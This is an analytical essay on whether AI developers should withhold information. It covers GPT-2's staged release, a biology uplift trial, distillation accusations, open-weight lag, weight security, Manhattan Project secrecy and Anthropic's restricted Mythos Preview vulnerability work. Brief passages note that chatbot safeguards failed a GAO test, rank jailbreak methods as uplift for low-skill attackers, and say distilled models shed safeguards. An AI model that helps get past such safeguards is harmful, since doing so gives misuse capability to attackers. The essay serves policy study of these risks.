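OpenAI monitored public forums for signs of misuse, including some forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, sorted possible wrongdoers into people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spam program, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored ones. They found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Those people showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussions to media attention after the announcement. OpenAI's warning may therefore have created an attention hazard, though apparently with little effect.

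In November, OpenAI still had not seen anyone go beyond discussing misuse. GPT-2 continued to need much human supervision to write consistently convincing messages, which limited its value for mass spam. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that people could adapt it to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, so misuse was possible even if OpenAI had not seen it.

These findings do not settle how much the full model would have helped. OpenAI published them alongside that model, so they cannot cover what people did with it after its release. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring forums reveals little about skilled groups that do not discuss their plans in public, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

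#### How the case reads now

Sam Altman's later judgement that the worry was misplaced has some support within OpenAI. The company's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the decision as "outsized caution" that came from expecting AI to advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and later left the company, disputed this account in March 2025. According to Nolan, he wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap, and that OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned. He feared that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who raised a concern. Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 documents support his account of the caution, because they discuss spam and disinformation and don't give a sudden leap in AI as a reason for the delay.

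Five years after the decision, Clark, who by then worked at Anthropic, wrote that well-founded forecasts about AI eventually come true, but that people have been bad at predicting when. Willison quoted the passage on his blog. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi accepted that the decision was a mistake but warned against concluding that it was stupid without understanding exactly why it was wrong.

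OpenAI probably overestimated how much GPT-2 would help people who meant harm. People with few skills could not get reliable results from it, and those with the most skill could build their own, so it would have helped only a fairly narrow group in between. Still, OpenAI could end the delay at any time, but it could not have recalled the weights once they were published. Its excess caution left other researchers without the full model for up to nine months. With a more dangerous model, releasing too early could have done far more harm than such a delay.

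As time passes, someone who means harm also becomes more likely to have the same information without the developer's disclosure. In May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy reproduced the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20, as Willison (2024) reported. That model has less than a tenth of the parameters of the one the Brown students trained, so the costs are not directly comparable. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. At that rate, a training run that cost $50,000 would cost $50 five years later. Kembery cautions that progress may slow, but a developer considering a long period of secrecy should expect the uplift from today's model to shrink as more people become able to build its equivalent.

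### Novices in a biology laboratory

OpenAI had to infer uplift from forum discussions and surveys. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. GAO did not make this comparison when it tested chatbots.

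Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of those with the internet alone, but this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate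 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. Under their statistical model, the probability that AI helped was about 86%.

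The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's success rate of 6.6% by this estimate gives a rise of about 2 percentage points, within a range from a fall of 2 to a rise of 9. This is only a rough guide to the quantity a in the earlier model, because completing laboratory exercises is far from carrying out an attack.

The trial is poor evidence that AI gives no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do not exclude the ratio between the groups that the forecasters predicted, so they may have been roughly right about it, but they clearly overestimated how many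 novices would finish.

Hong and colleagues suggest several explanations for the modest effect. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video teaches manual work better. People who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

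More than nine in ten people in the internet group failed, even with the open internet, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. Much of what they lacked was probably practical skill, which nobody can keep from people by leaving it out of a document. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the published information was far from sufficient. This conclusion does not apply to harm done with software, because someone can use a finished program without understanding how it works.

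#### Newer models and other users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and two of the newest became available to participants only in August 2025. Hong and colleagues point to later biology tools that make fewer errors in the tasks where the earlier models failed, and they expect people to get better at using AI. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. A newer model might correct the wrong sequences without improving anyone's handling of cells, so we cannot tell from this progress how much the overall effect has grown.

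The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. They may be closer than complete novices to the level of skill at which this kind of help makes the most difference. In other respects, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a hostile actor, since Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials and set the tasks separately.

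Even so, the trial is more informative than the tests developers often rely on. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, but these tests do not measure what a person can do with the answers. Hong and colleagues note that earlier public studies with human participants mostly involved planning on paper, and that the few with hands-on work were small or short. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the new trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say it had no authority over the design.

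### Marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to make a comparison like the one in the trial. In debates about open-weight models, the result is usually called marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what hostile actors can already do with existing models, search engines and books. Without this comparison, people could blame a model for every dangerous fact it repeats from a library.

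OpenAI reasoned in this way in November 2019. It said it was more inclined to release the largest version of GPT-2 because the credibility score of the model's text was only slightly higher than the next largest version's, at 6.91 compared with 6.72. But the score was 0.84 higher than that of the version that had been public since May, a difference more than four times as large. If a developer always compares a model with its previous release, small increases can add up to a large one without the developer ever finding a large marginal risk. The score also measured only how readers judged the text, while a spammer might care more about how cheaply the model could produce it.

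Moonshot AI's trimmed open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, raises the same difficulty. It looks safer than the untrimmed version but riskier than its predecessor. For a single decision, the sensible baseline is what hostile actors could get the day before, including from other companies. A body making rules for the whole industry would do better to use a fixed date as its baseline, so that it doesn't miss a series of small increases.

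A criminal may be able to get the same answer from a commercial chatbot as from a downloadable model, but the chatbot's developer can refuse requests, monitor use and close the account. A baseline that treats the two as equivalent therefore understates the marginal risk of releasing weights. GAO's results weaken this objection, because the safeguards of all four chatbots failed its test.

### Which information helps most

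The table ranks kinds of information by how much they would probably help a criminal or a small group. The order is a judgement based on Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, not a measurement, and it assumes that the model can do something dangerous.

| Information | What the recipient would still need | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Computers to run the model | People who could not afford to train it |
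| Ways past safeguards | Access to the chatbot | People with little skill |
| Training code and data | Money, computers and some expertise | Small, competent teams |
| New scientific ideas | Engineers and time to develop them | States and rival laboratories |
| Test results and incident reports | A way of obtaining the capability | People choosing among methods |
| The bare fact that something is possible | Nearly everything | Groups already close to doing it |

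Weights would help the most because the recipient doesn't have to pay for training. Shevlane and Dafoe expected them to matter most to people who can't afford to train a model, especially when training takes a lot of computing power. Having GPT-2's weights saved about $50,000. Kembery wrote in 2024 that training a model with ten times the computing power used for GPT-4 might cost billions of dollars. The largest models are also expensive to run, so their weights may be less useful to a lone criminal than to a well-funded group.

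A working method of bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is easier to use than model weights. It still ranks below them in how much it would help someone who means harm, because the developer can block it and attackers can often find another themselves. It also cannot give them more help than the chatbot is able to provide.

Training code and data help a team that is competent but not expert. More capable researchers can often reconstruct the code from a good paper, as the Brown students reconstructed the dataset.

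New scientific ideas could be the most useful information for a state that has its own engineers and computers. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that many groups may be able to recreate a model from a research paper even though very few could have had the original insight.

Test results and incident reports could help an attacker mainly by drawing attention to methods that work, but the forum discussions about GPT-2 suggest that publicity alone is little help to people who lack the skills to act on it. Facts about data centres, suppliers and staff would help someone steal or sabotage an AI system more than use one, so they do not fit the table.

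Knowing only that something is possible helps least, because almost all the work remains to be done. But for groups that already have the people and equipment, it can remove the doubt that kept them from funding an attempt. OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published a paper about it at the same time, so the speed of the replications cannot show how much knowing it was possible contributed on its own.

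## Whether secrecy keeps the information from capable adversaries

Weights, which came first in the ranking above, are also among the easier secrets to guard because they fill very large files on computers that the developer controls. A new training idea is harder to guard because someone can remember it and take it elsewhere. How well secrecy works therefore depends on the kind of information and how it might get out. Foreign intelligence services and well-funded rival laboratories are the hardest adversaries to keep information from because they can try several routes at once.

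### Espionage

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The case concerned engineering knowledge rather than model weights. According to the US Department of Justice, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with two technology companies in China.

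Spies can pass on almost any kind of information, and an insider can also explain what a stolen document means. Convictions are a poor guide to how often this happens, since they cover only people who were caught.

### Staff who leave and files that slip out

Employees who change jobs take unwritten knowledge with them, such as which experiments are worth running and which promising ideas have already failed. Redaction cannot stop this, and a spy would struggle to find such knowledge in files. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. An employer has a much weaker case against someone who takes only what they remember, and California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor.

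Staff moves do not clearly favour the laboratories that are behind. The research group Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that researchers move in both directions and that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Strict vetting can also backfire. In 1955 the United States deported the Chinese-born rocket scientist Qian Xuesen on unproven allegations of disloyalty, and he went on to build missiles for China.

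Some leaks are accidental. In March 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic had left thousands of unpublished files where anyone could open them, including a draft announcement of its unreleased model Claude Mythos. Days later the company accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code, and copies spread before it could have them removed. Anthropic blamed human error both times. The two leaks revealed plans and product code but no model weights. Accidents like these expose information kept on a company's everyday systems to customers and journalists as well as rivals.

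Model weights have leaked too, though the best-known case involved people who were allowed to have them. Meta gave approved researchers its Llama model in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly.

### Independent discovery

Competitors can sometimes work out a secret method without stealing it. Epoch AI mentions a small academic team that used limited public information to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

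A more recent example is the "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI previewed the first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computing used for o1, but calls its figure for o1 speculative.

Adversaries can discover ideas and methods independently, but they can't obtain the original weights that way. A company that sells a model can hardly hide that it works, however, so secrecy protects the method less once the model goes on sale.

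Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even a rival that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved further ahead.

It is often hard to tell how a competitor developed its model. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's R1 model may have drawn on both the company's own research and those outputs.

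### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one on them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The method transfers some of the stronger model's capabilities without requiring access to its code or weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

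Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence, but outsiders cannot check the records. The company also used the accusation to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported. In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the same three companies and three others, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

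Chinese researchers have trained AI models on the outputs of American ones. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, some of which openly discuss doing so. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and used them to improve a model made by Alibaba.

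People disagree about how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering and data. Epoch AI takes a view between these, guessing from patchy evidence that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not by a factor of ten.

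How well distillation works also depends heavily on the size of the model being trained. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Developers usually also need large-scale training by trial and error to produce strong reasoning, so collecting another model's answers is usually not enough.

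Keeping methods secret does not prevent distillation, because distillation uses the model's answers, which the company sells. To prevent it, the developer would have to restrict who can use the model or not release it. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. If their makers publish the weights, criminals can get some of the original model's capability without distilling it themselves.

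In July 2026 a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. Moonshot had announced that it would publish K3's weights.

### How long an advantage lasts

The lag of open-weight models behind the best closed ones gives a rough idea of how soon a leading capability reaches people its developer would have refused. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which no closed model had been clearly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months.

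Epoch AI used a lenient standard for catching up. Its scores are estimates, so it recalculated them many times from resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. If the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score, the lag rises to six months. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and developers do not always release their best closed models.

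The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked only at computer security. Its July 2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were 4 to 7 months behind. AISI tested them on 70 short tasks and on an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, and one released just under seven months earlier on the network attack. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the network attack than a model seven months older, so the 4-to-7-month range slightly understates its lag.

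CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also examined GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Capability | Models or period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| AISI | Computer security | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
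| AISI | Computer security | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| CAISI | Computer security | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | Computer security | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The figures come from different tests, so they do not show whether the gap is closing. AISI also cautioned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in ability it saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

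None of this directly measures how long information stays secret, because a developer can match another model's performance without learning anything confidential. The developers of GLM-5.2 may have used quite different methods from Anthropic's, and the weights of the Claude model it matched may still be secret.

A secret can also get out long before the lag suggests, because a rival that steals a method still has to find the chips and train a model, and an intelligence service may never release anything. In other cases the secret lasts longer than the lag, because the lag is measured from the closed model's release and the developer may have been using the model internally for months before that.

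The lag also depends on commercial decisions. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow even if nobody got better at keeping secrets. In April 2026, Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases.

The lag is therefore a reasonable estimate of how soon a criminal could download a comparable model and remove its safeguards, but it is very weak evidence of what a foreign government already has.

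### The case for tighter secrecy

The best-known call to lock down the AI laboratories is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expected AI systems to do the work of AI researchers within a few years, and thought companies were already discovering the methods this would require. In his view, the leading laboratories protected those methods about as well as an ordinary technology start-up would, so China could easily steal them. He believed the methods could give as much advantage as having ten or more times the computing power. Keeping them secret would preserve a lead, and with it the time for safety work that Bostrom thought a close race would eliminate.

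If Aschenbrenner's valuation is right, theft could cancel the whole computing advantage that Epoch AI describes. Epoch AI doubts that the spread of ideas between laboratories is worth that much, but it was considering gossip, job changes and public information. A state that systematically stole documents might gain considerably more.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), the American research organisation RAND set out what protecting model weights would involve. It defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

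| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of those states |

Nevo and colleagues thought that the fifth level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from government security agencies to reach it. They recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

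Developers have since tightened their security. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It designed them to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated states. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive projects and had moved some of its technology onto isolated computers. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels in its safety framework. Outsiders cannot easily verify how well these measures work.

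The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. Physical and technical barriers can protect them, and a developer can keep them secret without hiding its test results or accidents from the public. Ideas are harder to keep secret, and stopping employees from discussing them also slows the developer's own research.

### The Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner drew on the history of the atomic bomb, which includes at least one apparent success for secrecy. In 1940, physicists in the United States agreed not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists, relying on a misleading measurement of their own, turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much the American secrecy contributed to that choice.

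Secrecy did not keep the design of the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union. Fewer than one in a thousand employees of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, were spies, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. They supplied methods of producing the nuclear material, plans of a plant, and a tiny sample of uranium. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall separately provided the design of the plutonium bomb. Receiving it from two sources helped convince Soviet leaders that it was not disinformation, and they copied it for their first test in August 1949.

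The theft also weakened an American effort, with Western allies, to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore. The stolen design let Soviet engineers make good use of the poorer ore they had. Limits on AI chips could similarly become less effective if rivals obtained methods that require fewer chips.

David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb within a few years without spying, and that intelligence saved them perhaps two or three years. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin questioned whether it saved any time, because the physicists checked everything so laboriously, but he accepted that it spared them much uncertainty. Even a short delay might have mattered. The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test, and Stalin may have backed the invasion partly because he expected the bomb to deter the Americans.

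The US government also gave some of the information away. Within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, it published a long account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Some officials believed that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and some thought the Soviets would easily learn most of the contents anyway. Publication was also meant to help security, because tens of thousands of people had worked on the project and journalists were questioning them. With an official account, they would know what they could discuss and what they had to keep secret.

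The Smyth report helped the Soviet programme. It revealed the scale of the effort, pointed to methods that worked, and served as a textbook for thousands of engineers who could not be allowed to read intelligence files. The report had deliberate gaps, but Soviet spies could fill some of them. A person redacting a document has to guess what the adversary already knows, and the Americans in 1945 did not know how much the spies had taken.

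### Secrecy that binds only one side

The Manhattan Project kept its secrets better from Americans than from Soviet intelligence. *Restricted Data* (2021), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, describes three aims of the project's security: to stop spying by enemies, to stop spying by allies such as the Soviet Union, and to keep scientists, politicians and the public from seeing the whole project. Security failed at the second aim and largely succeeded at the others. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, worried that Congress would discover its budget and cut it off. Harry Truman received his first full briefing only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet intelligence had been following the work for years.

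OpenAI had a smaller case of the same kind. In early 2023 a hacker got into its internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions, as The New York Times reported in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff and board, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders who might have questioned whether OpenAI's security was good enough did not learn of the breach for over a year.

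A serious objection to secrecy is that a foreign intelligence service will break the law to read a company's files, while legislators, journalists and outside scientists generally will not. If the service succeeds, secrecy keeps the information only from the people who would check the developer. In the earlier model, secrecy does net harm when that much information leaks.

The objection is weaker where the main worry is criminals, who lack an intelligence service's means. It is also weaker for model weights, which the public does not need in order to judge a company. It matters most for measured capabilities, incidents and plans, because outside checks depend on this information and it would help a foreign state only modestly.

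### What a delay is worth

Supporters of secrecy can accept that most secrets eventually get out and still value a delay of a few months. AISI describes the open-weight lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others have similar capabilities without the safeguards. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but far too short to replace the old equipment in a country's hospitals and power stations.

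The value of the delay depends on whether someone uses the time to prepare defenses. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues argued in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) that competence in AI was already widespread and that governments should prepare for what "the worst people in the world" might do with the most advanced models. They wanted governments to test such models themselves and develop countermeasures with the companies, much as vaccine scientists work on dangerous pathogens in secure laboratories. A developer could support this work without publishing its weights or methods, but it would have to tell the government what its models can do.

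AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026 are an example of such preparation. The jump in hacking ability prompted international warnings, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to strengthen their basic security and use AI in their defences. If the developers had kept those capabilities entirely secret, organisations would not have been warned, and rivals could have spent the same months catching up.

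## What defenders lose when information is withheld

Disclosure can warn people, as it did in April 2026. It can also get more people looking for a solution, and it lets the solution reach those who need it. In the model above, these effects together make up d, the fall in the probability of successful misuse when defenders get the information.

The size of d depends on what defenders already know and what they can do. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that defenders, like attackers, may have counterfactual possession, meaning they would have the knowledge even without publication. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders don't know which one matters. It is redundant if a technology has only one obvious misuse. Publication also helps more when it leads many more people to work on the problem.

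Defenders who learn of a weakness may find that no good defence exists. The weakness may be part of how the system fundamentally works, or the attack may be strong enough to overwhelm any defence. If there is a defence, it still has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can change its code for every visitor at once, but other defences require millions of people to replace hardware or change their habits.

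All these conditions have to hold at once. Suppose that a complete defence would lower the probability of successful misuse by 2 percentage points if everyone used it. If publication raises the chance that someone develops it by 50 percentage points, and half of the people at risk adopt it, d is 2% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%, the figure in the earlier example. Even a very effective defence therefore has little benefit if few people adopt it. The benefit may be even lower than this calculation suggests, because attackers can target the people who haven't adopted the defence.

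### Why computer security favours disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe think that software flaws are often worth publishing once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, it removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically over the internet. Secrecy would also protect little, because attackers may well find the flaw themselves. There is a constant supply of software flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

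In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the locks of offices, hotels and apartment buildings where a single master key opens every door. Someone with an ordinary key to one of the doors could work out the master key. Publishing flaws was normal in computer security, Blaze's field, but nobody could patch this one remotely. Blaze acknowledged that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world and losing a useful system. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Publication did at least let owners decide whether to keep such locks, a choice they could not make while they believed the locks were safe.

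Drones are harder to defend against. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, airports and oil facilities had no cheap and effective protection against them, because a drone can approach many parts of a site from many directions. Managers given a detailed warning would have learned about a problem they could do little to solve.

How much defenders lose when pathogen research is withheld depends on the disease. Publication may save lives if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably soon. But some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine. Publishing research on how to make such a virus would help an attacker but do little to help doctors.

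Shevlane and Dafoe's most one-sided example is uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publishing the methods would have helped countries destroy one another's cities but would not have helped them build better shelters. Some basic facts about nuclear weapons, such as the size of the explosion and the danger of fallout, do help people protect themselves, but a government could publish those facts without publishing the enrichment methods.

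### Whether AI resembles software

The dispute over GPT-2 borrowed heavily from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using a term from that field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who replicated the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that a delay of several months was too long, because software flaws often stay private for only about a month. A month makes sense for software because a repair takes roughly that long, but newspaper readers could not be made less vulnerable to generated text that quickly.

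Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life, which is harder to change than code. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to abandon. Similarly, researchers can warn the public that machines may have written what they read, but constant suspicion is tiring and may lead people to distrust even true reports.

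Some researchers hoped that software could detect AI-generated material, so that people would not have to. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this would be enough, because a detector for fake voices, for example, might have to listen to private calls, use a lot of computing power and wrongly flag real people. They also thought that large companies such as Facebook, which would have to build many of the defences, had enough expertise to make the relevant discoveries without published research. This is reasonable for Facebook, but would not hold for a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software.

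They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

The University of Washington team that built Grover designed it to write fake news because they thought imitating a malicious user would help researchers prepare for one. They published the code for building the model and the dataset, gave the larger version's weights to researchers who asked by email, and released those weights to everyone several months later. They argued that malicious actors could easily build such a model anyway, that defenders need to know the attack, and that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on people not knowing about it.

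Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, also favoured openness. He at first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a language model in full, he wrote that these models carried dangers, but that researchers needed access to them to expose and guard against misuse. Both positions support publication, and a person can consistently hold them at different times. But someone who favours publishing whether or not a model is dangerous needs to explain what kind of danger would justify withholding it.

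The team that built Grover found that the model could help detect its own fake articles. But when they used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, it had trouble with the ones that remained unless they trained it on many new examples. An attacker with the detector could filter articles in the same way, as OpenAI acknowledged about its own detector. These findings support giving researchers the model while reserving the detector for the platforms that use it.

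Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about fake text and voices. By 2026 the most urgent concern about AI misuse was hacking, which often exploits flaws in code that someone can patch. Disclosure should therefore help defenders more here than Shevlane and Dafoe expected it to in AI generally, if people can write and install the patches fast enough.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not plan a general release because it had not yet developed safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous uses. It expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and wanted defenders to use the time until then. The company therefore restricted access to the capability but publicly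 disclosed its existence.

At launch, Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The choice of partners makes sense because a few organisations can fix software for everyone else. A patch from Microsoft, for example, protects people who have never heard of Mythos. The independent programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction the same day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

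The first flaws repaired included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. For unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the details of each flaw. Nobody can work out the details from a hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. This lets a company keep a flaw secret and still prove later what it knew and when.

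According to a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. Most of these figures come from Anthropic and companies with early access, but outside security firms checked some of the findings in open-source software. Of the 1,752 checked findings that the model had rated high or critical, 1,587 were real flaws and 1,094 were confirmed to be that severe.

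Repairs were much slower than discoveries. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. Several maintainers, many of them volunteers, said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, about as long as Shevlane and Dafoe assumed, but too many flaws arrived at once for maintainers to keep up.

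Anthropic's public count of flaws of every severity shows how the queue has grown. The May figures below are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures are from the current dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
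| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the number still unpatched almost tripled. The true number may be smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some may be mistaken.

Anthropic was also holding flaws that it had not reported. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports checked in this way. It blamed limited capacity for the delay. Until Anthropic reports a flaw, its secrecy keeps what it knows from the maintainer as well as from everyone else. The security company VulnCheck found 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. These cases are few, but they confirm that other people are finding the same flaws, and some of the people looking may be attackers.

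The industry custom, which Anthropic follows, is to publish a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. A fixed deadline works well when each maintainer has a few flaws to repair. When a maintainer has hundreds, the deadline may pass before many of them are repaired, and publication would then help attackers more than defenders. But dropping the deadline would remove some of the pressure on maintainers to repair flaws.

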